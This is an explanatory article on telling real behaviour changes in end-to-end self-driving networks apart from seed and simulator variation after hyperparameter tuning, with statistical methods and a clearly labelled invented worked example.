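# Diagnosing unexpected behaviour changes in deep networks after hyperparameter tuning

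## How driving networks are trained and why they are hard to read

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Developers of automated vehicles use such networks to recognise what a camera shows and, increasingly, to choose the car's path. The engineers who train a network also choose a few values that the data do not supply, such as the learning rate and the batch size. These values are called hyperparameters, or training settings, and searching for good ones is called hyperparameter tuning. A model's recipe is the complete set of settings, data and code that produces it. Tuning can cause problems that are hard to notice, because the retrained network can do as well as its predecessor, or better, on the examples held back for checking but behave differently on the road or in simulation. Diagnosing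 such a change means establishing that it is real, describing it, and tracing it to a setting and to something inside the network.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is the unit that computes one of these sums, its activation is its output for a given input, and its weights are the multipliers in the sum. In a driving network, the first list contains pixel values and the last contains the output, such as a steering angle.

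Neural networks steered cars as early as 1989, but the usual starting point for current work is a system from NVIDIA. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network with nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters to turn the image from one front camera into a steering command. The training examples came from about 72 hours of human driving, and each paired a video frame with the driver's command at that moment. The team used mean squared error as the loss, which is the measure of how wrong the network is during training. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the network's commands and the driver's.

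The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. An algorithm called back-propagation computes all these slopes in one backward pass through the layers. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small distance downhill:

w ← w − η · gradient

Here η (eta) is the learning rate. If a weight is 0.5000 and its gradient is 2, an update with a learning rate of 3e-4 (0.0003) changes the weight to 0.4994, and one with 1e-4 changes it to 0.4998. The computer updates all the weights at once and repeats this many thousands of times on fresh examples.

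### The settings, and the score that picks them

The learning rate sets the length of each step. The batch size is the number of examples whose gradients the computer averages for each step. A larger batch gives a steadier average but fewer steps in each pass through the data, or epoch. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained a planner on 250,000 samples in batches of 128, or about 1,950 steps per epoch. Batches of 1,024 would have given about 240.

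Weight decay discourages large weights by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each update. A schedule changes the learning rate during training, usually from larger steps to smaller ones. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training inputs. Bojarski and colleagues needed it because human drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings held few examples of recovery. They added images shifted and rotated as if the car had strayed, and labelled each with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds. When the loss is a sum of several terms, loss weights set how much each term counts.

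Published recipes differ on most of this. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a learning rate of 2e-4, batches of 528, 20 epochs and no weight decay for its planner, GTRS. The team trained one version of GTRS on rotated camera views. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also reports no weight decay, but a learning rate of 1e-4, batches of 128 and 10 epochs. Gagvani and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as Sun's team, with no schedule and no augmentation.

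No formula gives the right values in advance, so engineers train a network for each candidate recipe, score it on a validation set (examples kept out of training) and keep the winner. Ranking networks by a single score can hide losses. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) observed in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* that a model optimised for average accuracy may perform worse on rare, difficult cases in exchange for precision on the easy, common ones. Scores that combine several measures can also hide losses. Sun and colleagues compare planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, by an aggregate of nine sub-scores. Their planner beats another called DiffusionDriveV2 by 90.1 to 87.5 on the aggregate but trails it by 78.4 to 91.0 on one sub-score, extended comfort. These are two different planners, but an engineer who ranks recipes for the same planner by the aggregate could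 miss a similar loss.

### What an engineer can inspect

The older way to build a self-driving car divides the work among modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes one such layout. A localisation layer estimates where the car is. A perception module detects and classifies objects, marks the drivable area and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. A prediction module forecasts where those road users will go, and a planning module then selects a trajectory, a series of future positions for the car. According to Tampuu and colleagues, Stanley, which won the DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless cars in 2005, ran about thirty software modules in six layers.

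If such a car brakes late for a pedestrian, the engineer can check the log to see when the pedestrian first appeared in the list of detected objects. A late entry points to perception. If the entry came in time, the engineer checks whether the prediction module forecast that the pedestrian would step into the road. If it did, the fault lies in planning or in the brakes. Tampuu and colleagues count this ability to trace an error to its source as a major advantage of modular systems. They also point out that no later module can use information the object list leaves out. For example, a planner that receives only boxes around detected objects cannot infer a hidden car from the reflection of its headlights.

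An end-to-end network replaces the chain with one learned function from camera images to a steering command or a trajectory. This removes the object list, the forecast, and the interfaces where engineers could test each part separately. Bojarski and colleagues intended their last three layers to act as a controller, but noted that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the layers that extract features and those that steer. Ten years later, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) still names the lack of interpretability as a significant challenge for the approach. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) write that, in practice, this leads to expensive rounds of data curation and retraining, "guided mainly by best guesses".

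The distinction between modular and end-to-end systems is not absolute. Perception modules are usually neural networks too, so engineers can inspect a modular stack mainly at the interfaces between modules. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) also points to hybrids that are trained end to end but produce intermediate outputs engineers can check.

Even a simple end-to-end planner produces intermediate results that can be inspected. The Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS), built by Gagvani and colleagues, takes a single front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight). A pretrained image network with fixed weights turns the image into a 32-by-32 grid of vectors. The past motion and the instruction are combined into another vector of 384 numbers, called the query. Four transformer blocks, layers that let one vector draw information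 selectively from many others, update the query with information from the image vectors. The network uses the final query to generate 50 candidate trajectories, each covering five seconds in 20 steps of acceleration and turning rate. A second part of the network estimates how far each candidate will be from the human driver's trajectory, and the planner chooses the one with the lowest estimate.

The SMTS loss has four terms. The first pulls the five best candidates towards the human trajectory, and the second trains the estimates. The third trains the estimates on slightly distorted trajectories, and the fourth trains the network to produce a depth map of the scene. These last two each have a tenth of the weight of the others. Other planners of this family differ mainly in where the candidates come from. GTRS adds 100 generated trajectories to a fixed list of 8,192, and Sun and colleagues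 combine 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles to get 262,144 candidates.

If a planner like SMTS brakes late, the engineer can tell whether none of the 50 candidates brakes early enough, or one does but scores too low to be selected. SMTS often selects a poor candidate when better ones are available. On average, its selection ranks about 17th of 50 in closeness to the human trajectory. But the candidates and their scores do not show why the network scored one above another, and the engineer has only the activations and weights to work that out.

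### Why the weights do not read like code

A programmer who wants to know why a car running ordinary software braked can search the source code for the relevant function. A driving network is harder to read because its individual weights have no names, and the effect of each depends on the others.

Comparing two such files line by line does not help much either. If two neurons in a layer are swapped together with all their connections, many entries in the file change, but the network still computes the same function. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general example from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Applying an invertible matrix to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow produces an identical model with entirely different coordinates.

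A more promising unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a red light. Elhage and colleagues treat features as directions. In a layer of two neurons, every activation pattern is a point on a plane, and a feature is an arrow from the origin. If the arrow lies along an axis, an engineer can read the feature from a single neuron. Otherwise, the feature is spread over both neurons, each of which may also carry parts of other features. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic.

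One explanation for why training produces such a tangle is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with very small networks and artificial data. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

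This arrangement makes the features interfere with each other. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers at cos 72°, or about 0.31, along each of its neighbours. A nonlinear step can filter out a signal that weak. But if both neighbours of a third feature occur together, the absent third feature registers at 0.62, while the two present features register at only 0.19 each. Training can tolerate this as long as such coincidences are rare.

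Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what carries over from toy networks to real ones. Later theory has kept the idea of superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that when a network has many more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron. For image networks the observations are mixed. Elhage and colleagues point to InceptionV1, an image classifier with many early neurons that cleanly detect curves and similar patterns, while *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025) summarises studies that found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several different patterns. Motzkus and Bernhard assume polysemantic neurons in their work on GTRS and a second driving planner. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, whereas frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.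 If that holds in driving networks, the features for unusual hazards may be among the hardest to locate.

The loss also does nothing to keep features easy to interpret. NVIDIA deliberately based its 2016 loss on the steering command alone. Bojarski and colleagues argued that engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because people find them easy to interpret, which doesn't guarantee the best driving. Recognisable features can still appear. When their network was shown an unpaved road, activations in its first two layers traced the road's outline, though nobody had trained it to find one. In SMTS, the loss ties only the trajectories, their scores and the depth map to things a person could name. It has no term for pedestrians or brake lights. Researchers now use sparse autoencoders to try to separate a trained network's features. These are small networks that rewrite activations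 as a few active features from a large dictionary.

### An invented case

The following worked example, including its numbers, is invented. A team already uses an end-to-end planner and retrains it with a lower learning rate and a larger batch size.

| Invented case | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 3e-4 | 1e-4 |
| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 |
| Open-loop error | 1.42 m | 1.40 m |
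| Closed-loop success | 172 of 220 routes | 163 of 220 routes |

Open-loop evaluation compares the model's output with recorded driving, without letting the output affect what happens next. The error in the table is the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions across all time steps. Closed-loop evaluation lets the model drive, here in a simulator, so its actions change what it sees next. The invented test has as many routes as Bench2Drive, a public simulator benchmark. Success means completing a route without any infraction, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) defines it for that benchmark.

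The new recipe lowers validation error by two centimetres, and researchers rank planners on gaps of that size. On a Waymo dataset, Gagvani and colleagues report errors of 1.48, 1.49 and 1.50 m for three competing planners and 1.40 m for SMTS (the invented new model has the same figure by coincidence). A team that tunes by validation error would therefore keep the new recipe. But in the simulator, the success rate has dropped from 78.2% to 74.1%, and testers report that the car brakes late.

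The invented team changed two settings at once, and under plain gradient descent both changes reduce how far the weights move. The new recipe makes a quarter as many updates in each pass through the data, and each update is a third as long for the same gradient. The settings are therefore obvious candidates for the cause, but each success count comes from only one trained network. A second network trained with the old recipe and a different seed (the number that sets the initial weights, the order of the data and the random augmentations) would probably not complete exactly 172 routes either.

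## Testing whether the change is larger than run-to-run variation

In the invented case, the gap of nine routes between the old network and the new one is a sum of three parts:

observed gap = difference between the recipes' averages + difference due to seeds + difference due to the simulator

The team wants to know the difference between the two recipes' averages. But the seed moves each network somewhat above or below its recipe's average, and the simulator adds a further difference if its traffic varies between runs. With one network per recipe, the team sees only the combined effect of recipe, seed and simulator. Driving the same two networks over more routes would not separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the seed. To separate them, the team has to train several networks with the same recipe and measure how much they differ, which is the run-to-run variation.

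### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently in other settings, because an engineer can't use the validation score to choose between them.

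Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. Both pairs fit the early counts but imply different epidemics later. In the team's simulation, two pairs that fitted the data identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value of D determined which pair the fitting procedure returned.

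In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the seed. On ordinary validation images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.1 percentage points. The copies were also given a stress test, which is an evaluation on inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images correlated only weakly with accuracy on the pixelated ones, and the correlation's confidence interval included zero.

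A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million other images, did better on average, but its 30 copies still varied. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images, 0.8 on pixelated images and 1.9 on images with reduced contrast.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from failures that the training data make unavoidable. They mention a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they suspected. Any network that scores well on such data has to use the ink, so every copy should show the same defect. Copies from an underspecified recipe fail in different ways. In the invented case, if every network from the new recipe brakes late and none from the old one does, the new settings caused it. If late braking depends on the seed under both recipes, going back to the old settings will not reliably remove it.

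### How tiny differences grow during training

Training both recipes with the same seed does not remove run-to-run variation from the comparison, because training amplifies differences far smaller than a change of recipe. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, training 100 networks for each source. The networks were 14-layer classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights changed, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for the rounding behaviour of a graphics-card library. With everything varying, it was 0.26, well below the roughly 0.47 expected if the sources acted separately and their variances added.

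Summers and Dinneen then removed all of this randomness and changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest step a 32-bit number allows, on the order of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. After three epochs, the altered network had an accuracy of 41.27% and the original 30.85%, though both ended near 90%. Across 100 such changes, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 percentage points, close to the 0.26 for all sources of randomness together. Pairs of these networks gave different labels to 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% for pairs that shared no randomness. Any source of randomness that changes even one weight therefore produces most of the run-to-run variation.

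A new learning rate changes every weight at the first update. Two networks trained from the same seed, one with the old rate and one with the new, will therefore drift apart both because the rate continues to affect training and because training amplifies that first difference. Even with a shared seed, the pair provides only one sample per learning rate.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured when during training this sensitivity is greatest. Their spawn-and-perturb procedure has five steps:

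1. Choose the initial weights of a network.
2. Train it up to a chosen step t.
3. Make two copies and add a small disturbance of size σ to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end with identical batches, augmentations and arithmetic.
5. Measure how far apart the finished networks are.

Earlier experiments gave the two copies different batches from step t onwards, which mixes the sensitivity at step t with all the randomness that follows. A single disturbance at step t isolates that sensitivity.

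For the fifth step, the main measure is the loss barrier. If θ and θ′ are the weights of the finished networks and L is the training loss, the barrier is

max over α between 0 and 1 of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

The first term is the loss of a blended network, whose weights are a weighted average of the two networks' weights. The other terms subtract the same weighted average of the two networks' losses. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the half-and-half blend has a loss of 1.6, the barrier is at least 1.5 and the networks lie in separate valleys of the loss. If the barrier is near zero, they lie in the same valley.

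Kwok's team found that disturbing even one weight at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier in a 20-layer classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The same disturbance had much less effect when they applied it 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only disturbances of about 10% of the initial weight scale produced a barrier.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether the two copies could be the same network with its neurons in a different order. They searched for a reordering that would match one copy to the other, but this did not lower the barriers. They cannot rule out that a better search would, but they take the result as evidence that the networks compute different functions.

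The recipe affects how sensitive training is to a disturbance. Quadrupling the batch size made the networks more stable, as did extending the learning-rate warm-up (a gradual rise at the start) from 2% to 20% of training. A wider, shallower architecture helped most. Weight decay made training less stable, and so did Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight. Even the wide network with the long warm-up kept a barrier when the disturbance came at the very start. Image networks that began from pre-trained weights were generally more stable than those that began from random weights, but more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

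Sharing a checkpoint from early in training does not make two later networks comparable. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then switched the randomness on, and found almost as much variation in final accuracy as when it was on from the start. This seems to conflict with the early unstable phase, but the two experiments measure different things, because Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once, while fresh randomness disturbs them at every step of the remaining 450 epochs. Networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers on individual examples.

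The invented team's new recipe has a batch four times larger, the same factor that Kwok and colleagues tested, and a lower learning rate, so its networks may vary less than those of the old recipe. Loss barriers on small images do not translate into success rates on routes, so the team should measure the spread under each recipe instead of assuming that the spreads are equal. A later section covers how the same settings affect the features a network learns.

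### Luck on the test set and real differences

Two networks can disagree on a tenth of the images and still be equally good. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same recipe. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst networks. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the networks in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the seeds that did well on one set of images had almost no advantage on new ones.

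The explanation lies in the individual images. Let εᵢ be the share of networks that get image i wrong. If mistakes on different images are independent of each other, the variance of the error rate on a test set of n images is

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Only images that are classified correctly with some seeds and incorrectly with others add to this sum. For CIFAR-10, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, nearly all of the observed 0.149. Jordan proved that subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance, then multiplying by n/(n − 1), estimates the variance that would remain with an unlimited supply of test images. The square root of this estimate, the standard deviation in real quality, was 0.033 points.

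Differences in accuracy between runs were much larger on unfamiliar kinds of images. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers with one recipe and estimated that their true accuracy on ordinary validation images had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same kinds of object, it was 0.257 points. Among 50 such networks, we would expect some pair to differ by more than a point on sketches, and testing on more sketches would not remove that difference. Networks that did well on sketches were not predictably better on ObjectNet, another collection of unfamiliar images. These results agree with the stress tests of 2020 and show that the variation on unfamiliar images is more than sampling noise from a limited test set.

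In Jordan's experiments, a learning rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance. Doubling it raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but Jordan estimated that the variance in real quality grew about fivefold.

Closed-loop driving probably resembles the sketches more than the ordinary images. A network that brakes slightly late reaches positions and speeds that are rare in the recordings, and its next input comes from that unfamiliar state. Validation on recorded drives stays close to the training data. Networks trained with the same recipe should therefore agree closely on open-loop error and less closely in the simulator, so a small spread in validation error doesn't show that the simulator results are equally steady.

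### How much driving scores vary

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, measured run-to-run variation in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their network, CILRS, takes one camera image, the car's speed and a route command, and outputs the controls. They trained it on 10 hours of driving by an automated expert. An episode counted as a success if the car reached its goal in time without a collision.

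Two of these networks, identical except for the seed, failed in opposite ways in dense traffic. One tended to apply more throttle and often ran into other vehicles. The other crashed less but kept stopping, even when there was no hazard, and ran out of time more often. An engineer who had changed a setting between the two training runs would have seen a clear change in braking and could easily have blamed the setting.

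Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network 12 times and reported what they call the variance of the success rate:

| Traffic | Random initial weights | Weights partly pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Empty town | 23% | 4% |
| Regular | 26% | 12% |
| Dense | 42% | 38% |

It is unclear which statistic these percentages represent. A success rate lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25, and 42% is therefore not literally a variance. The paper says that the success rate "can change by up to 42%", which sounds more like a range. If the numbers are in squared percentage points, the two values for dense traffic correspond to standard deviations of 6.5 and 6.2 points. Under any of these interpretations, the variation grows with traffic, and pre-training reduces it greatly in an empty town but hardly at all in dense traffic.

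A recent planner shows a much smaller spread. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) modified an existing planner to give more weight to things with little visible motion, such as waiting pedestrians. The modified planner reached a driving score of 96.52 ± 0.65 over three seeds on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive. It beat a control version that distributed the weight uniformly on all three seeds, by an average of 0.60 points. The team describes this margin as "within seed variation". If the two versions were equally good, one of them would still win all three comparisons a quarter of the time.

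Several things could explain the contrast with the 2019 results. A driving score gives partial credit for a route with an infraction, whereas a success rate gives none for a route that isn't completed successfully. MOVER also scores close to the maximum of 100, so there are few routes where the outcome could depend on the seed. CILRS succeeded in only 42% of dense-traffic episodes under training conditions and 24% in a new town with new weather. The term εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) in the formula for independent mistakes is largest when a case fails half the time, and a hard benchmark has more such cases.

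Three seeds also give a very imprecise estimate of the spread. If 0.65 is a standard deviation and the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.3 to 4 points. The result therefore does not establish that current planners vary little between seeds, and a team cannot use 0.65 as the estimate for its own planner.

Part of the variation comes from the simulator. Codevilla and colleagues note that the CARLA version they used has "significant non-determinism", so they report averages over three runs. In the new town and weather, the standard deviation for CILRS was 2 points in empty and regular traffic and 8 points in dense traffic. A single pass over the routes can give a misleading score even if the network's weights never change.

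To separate the two kinds of variation, a team can train R networks and let each drive all the routes K times. The spread between repeated drives of one network estimates the simulator variance, σ²_sim. The spread between the networks' averages estimates σ²_train + σ²_sim/K, where σ²_train is the variance due to training. Subtracting σ²_sim/K leaves the training variance. The variance of the recipe's overall average is

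σ²_train/R + σ²_sim/(R × K)

Repeating the simulation takes little compute and is worth doing when traffic is dense, but extra drives reduce only the second term. Even a hundred drives with one network leave the uncertainty due to its seed unchanged. Training more networks reduces both terms.

### Testing the invented case

The hypothetical team starts with the two networks it already has. Both drove the same 220 routes, so the team can compare the networks route by route.

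| Invented case | New network succeeds | New network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old network succeeds | 152 routes | 20 routes |
| Old network fails | 11 routes | 37 routes |

On 189 routes the outcome is the same, and these routes cannot favour either network. The evidence is in the other 31, of which 20 newly fail and 11 newly pass. If the two networks were equally good, each of these routes would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like the toss of a coin. The exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 11:

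p = 2 × [C(31,0) + C(31,1) + … + C(31,11)] / 2³¹ ≈ 0.15

Here C(31,k) is the number of ways to choose k routes out of 31. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A test that ignored the pairing and compared only the totals, 172 and 163, would give a p of about 0.31.

With only 31 informative routes, the test would miss many real differences, so a p of 0.15 does not show that the networks are equally good. Even a very small p would show only that these two networks differ, and networks trained with the same recipe can differ too, as CILRS networks did in 2019. The team can compare the recipes only if it treats each trained network, rather than each route, as one observation.

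It therefore trains five networks with each recipe, all with different seeds. The old recipe now averages 77.6% and the new one 74.0%, each with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The t statistic divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, the amount by which that difference would typically vary if the team repeated the whole experiment:

t = (77.6 − 74.0) / √(1.6²/5 + 1.6²/5) = 3.6 / 1.01 ≈ 3.6

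For two groups of five, a t at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time if the recipes had the same true average. The team can conclude that the drop is real, but its size is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 5.9 points. Welch's version of the test is safer here because it does not assume that both recipes vary equally, and batch size and learning rate can change the spread. It gives the same answer when the group sizes and standard deviations are equal.

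The ten networks give a standard deviation of 1.6 points per network, so the difference between two networks trained with the same recipe has a standard deviation of 1.6 × √2, or about 2.3 points. A gap as large as the 4.1 points in the first comparison would therefore appear about 7% of the time without any change of recipe.

The standard deviation between runs can also be used to estimate how many routes should change outcome when only the seed changes. It is 1.6 points, or about 3.5 routes, which gives a variance of about 12.4. If failures on different routes are independent, this variance equals the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over the routes, where εᵢ is the probability that a network trained with the recipe fails route i. Two such networks differ on route i with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), so they should differ on about 25 routes. Most of the 31 changed outcomes in the table could therefore be due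 to the seeds. An engineer who watched the 20 newly failed routes to find the effect of the new settings would spend much of that time on routes the settings did not affect.

The test treats the 220 routes as fixed, so it shows only that the new recipe does worse on this benchmark. To claim the same for other roads, the team would have to repeat the comparison on routes it has not used.

### How many seeds to train

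Five networks per recipe were enough in the invented case because the drop was more than twice the standard deviation. In general, the number of networks needed per recipe is approximately

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and δ is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ. With these values, the formula becomes n ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ².

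For σ = 1.6 and δ = 3.6, this gives 3.1, which rounds up to four networks per recipe. The formula assumes that σ is known exactly, so it slightly underestimates the number needed for such small groups. The t-test would detect the drop about 75% of the time with four networks per recipe and nearly 90% of the time with five. The team would need 13 networks per recipe to detect half that drop, 1.8 points, and 41 to detect a drop of one point. If its planner varied as much as CILRS may have done in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, detecting even the 3.6-point drop would take about 50 networks per recipe.

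Few teams can train 50 planners to check one setting. If the simulator contributes much of the spread, they can drive each network through the routes several times or use routes with less random traffic. They can also accept that small changes will go undetected and choose δ as the smallest loss that would stop a release. Retraining the old recipe a few times gives a first estimate of σ, and those runs are useful for every later comparison. With five networks the estimate is rough, since an observed 1.6 points is compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 4.6.

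The team should choose the number of seeds before looking at the results. If it keeps adding seeds until p drops below 0.05, its false positive rate will exceed the intended 5%.

A fair comparison also depends on how the old network was chosen. Teams sometimes train several seeds and keep the best, and Codevilla and colleagues report the best of five in one of their tables. With a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the best of five seeds scores on average 1.9 points above the mean of its recipe. If the old network in the invented case was selected this way on the same routes, selection could account for almost half of the original 4.1-point gap. Jordan's split of the test images suggests that little of this advantage may carry over to new cases. The comparison should therefore use all the seeds of both recipes.

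The t-test covers only the success rate. The team can now use its ten networks to measure separately whether the new recipe also makes the car brake later.

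## Describing what changed in the driving

The invented team's testers say that the car brakes late. That leaves open where it brakes late, by how much, and compared with what. A claim the team can test names a set of situations, a quantity to measure in them, and the networks to compare. For a stationary vehicle ahead, the quantity could be the distance d that remains when the car first brakes at speed v. To stop in time, the car then needs a steady deceleration of at least

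v² / (2d)

A car travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) that starts braking 40 m from a stationary vehicle must decelerate at 2.5 m/s² to stop in time. If it starts one second later, it has 26 m left and must decelerate at 3.8 m/s². Measurements could therefore disprove the claim that networks from the new recipe start braking later behind stationary vehicles. Open-loop error is the easiest evidence to check, but it can easily fail to show such a change.

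### Low error on recorded drives

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering networks for the CARLA simulator. They varied the training data, network depth and settings such as loss, augmentation and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They scored each network at several points in training, on recordings and in 25 simulated trips among traffic. They then discarded the half with the highest error and, for the rest, compared squared steering error with success rate in an unfamiliar town.

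The strength of the correlation depended on the recordings. Its absolute value was only 0.39 with front-camera images from an expert's ordinary drives. It rose to 0.54 when the team disturbed the expert's steering to include recoveries, and to 0.77 with images from two side cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. A network's error on views away from the expert's path therefore correlated more strongly with how well it drove than its error on the path itself.

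The experiment also imitated hyperparameter tuning. For each of six training choices in each of two towns, the team checked whether the option with the lowest squared error also produced the best driver. It did in 6 of the 12 cases, while picking at random would have been right in four or five. The team also tried a different measure, the share of frames in which the steering is off by more than 10% of the expert's angle. The option that scored best on this measure produced the best driver in 10 of the 12 cases. That is encouraging, but the team had selected this measure using the same networks.

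Two of the networks had similar average errors, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made large, brief mistakes in turns, which hardly affected its average. These networks controlled only the steering, while the expert supplied throttle and brake, so none of them could have braked late. But averaging hides brief braking errors in the same way. Suppose braking begins in 2% of the validation frames and a new recipe adds half a metre of error in those frames. If it also removes three centimetres of error from every other frame, the average error falls by two centimetres, as much as in the invented case.

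Later work on a stronger driving network also found that validation loss was a worse way to choose a model than simulated driving. Klingner, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, trained TransFuser, which combines camera and laser-scanner data, four times and tested it every five epochs. Choosing the version with the lowest validation loss gave an average driving score of 17.5 in an unseen town, while choosing by simulated driving on 12 long routes in other towns gave 27.1. All the candidates in each comparison came from a single training run, so differences in architecture can't explain the gap.

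### How small errors compound

A recorded drive resets the car to the human's position at every frame, but in closed loop one mistake can lead to another. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, uses a known bound to express the risk:

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + O(T²ε)

J is the expected cost of a drive, T is the number of decisions and ε is the network's error rate on the expert's states. The square comes from the worst case, in which one mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and every later decision is wrong too. At 20 decisions per second, a one-minute drive has 1,200 decisions. With an error rate of one in 10,000, a network makes an average of 0.12 mistakes per drive if it recovers immediately and about 70 if it never recovers.

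Real networks fall between these extremes, and a network with low error can also drive well. Kieto's network had an average steering error of 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. It drove for hours without a collision in Kieto's own runs, and sometimes returned to the road after leaving it. But Kieto watched these runs without logging them as a benchmark, and the road had no other traffic.

Nothing in that result concerns braking for other vehicles. The training recordings contained no traffic, and only 2% of the five-frame windows included any braking, so a network that never braked would have been right about the brake in the other 98%. Kieto's figures also show how a total loss can hide one control. Between the end of the first epoch and the released version, the validation loss fell about eightfold, while the average brake error rose from 0.009 to 0.017. (The first value comes from a single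 evaluation.)

### Copying the car's own motion

Open-loop scores can also mislead because the recorded inputs often reveal the action the network is supposed to predict. Many planners receive the ego status, which is the car's own speed, acceleration and similar measurements. When a human driver brakes for three seconds, a camera running at ten frames per second records about 30 frames. In all but the first few, the car is already slowing down, so a network can predict the rest of the stop by continuing the current motion. In closed loop, no human has started to brake, so the network has to begin the stop itself.

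De Haan and colleagues described this kind of failure in 2019 as causal confusion, in which an imitating network relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it. Here the stationary vehicle causes the braking, which makes the speed fall. The falling speed is a spurious feature, an input pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual planner design, which makes the shortcut easy to learn by mixing ego status with scene information.

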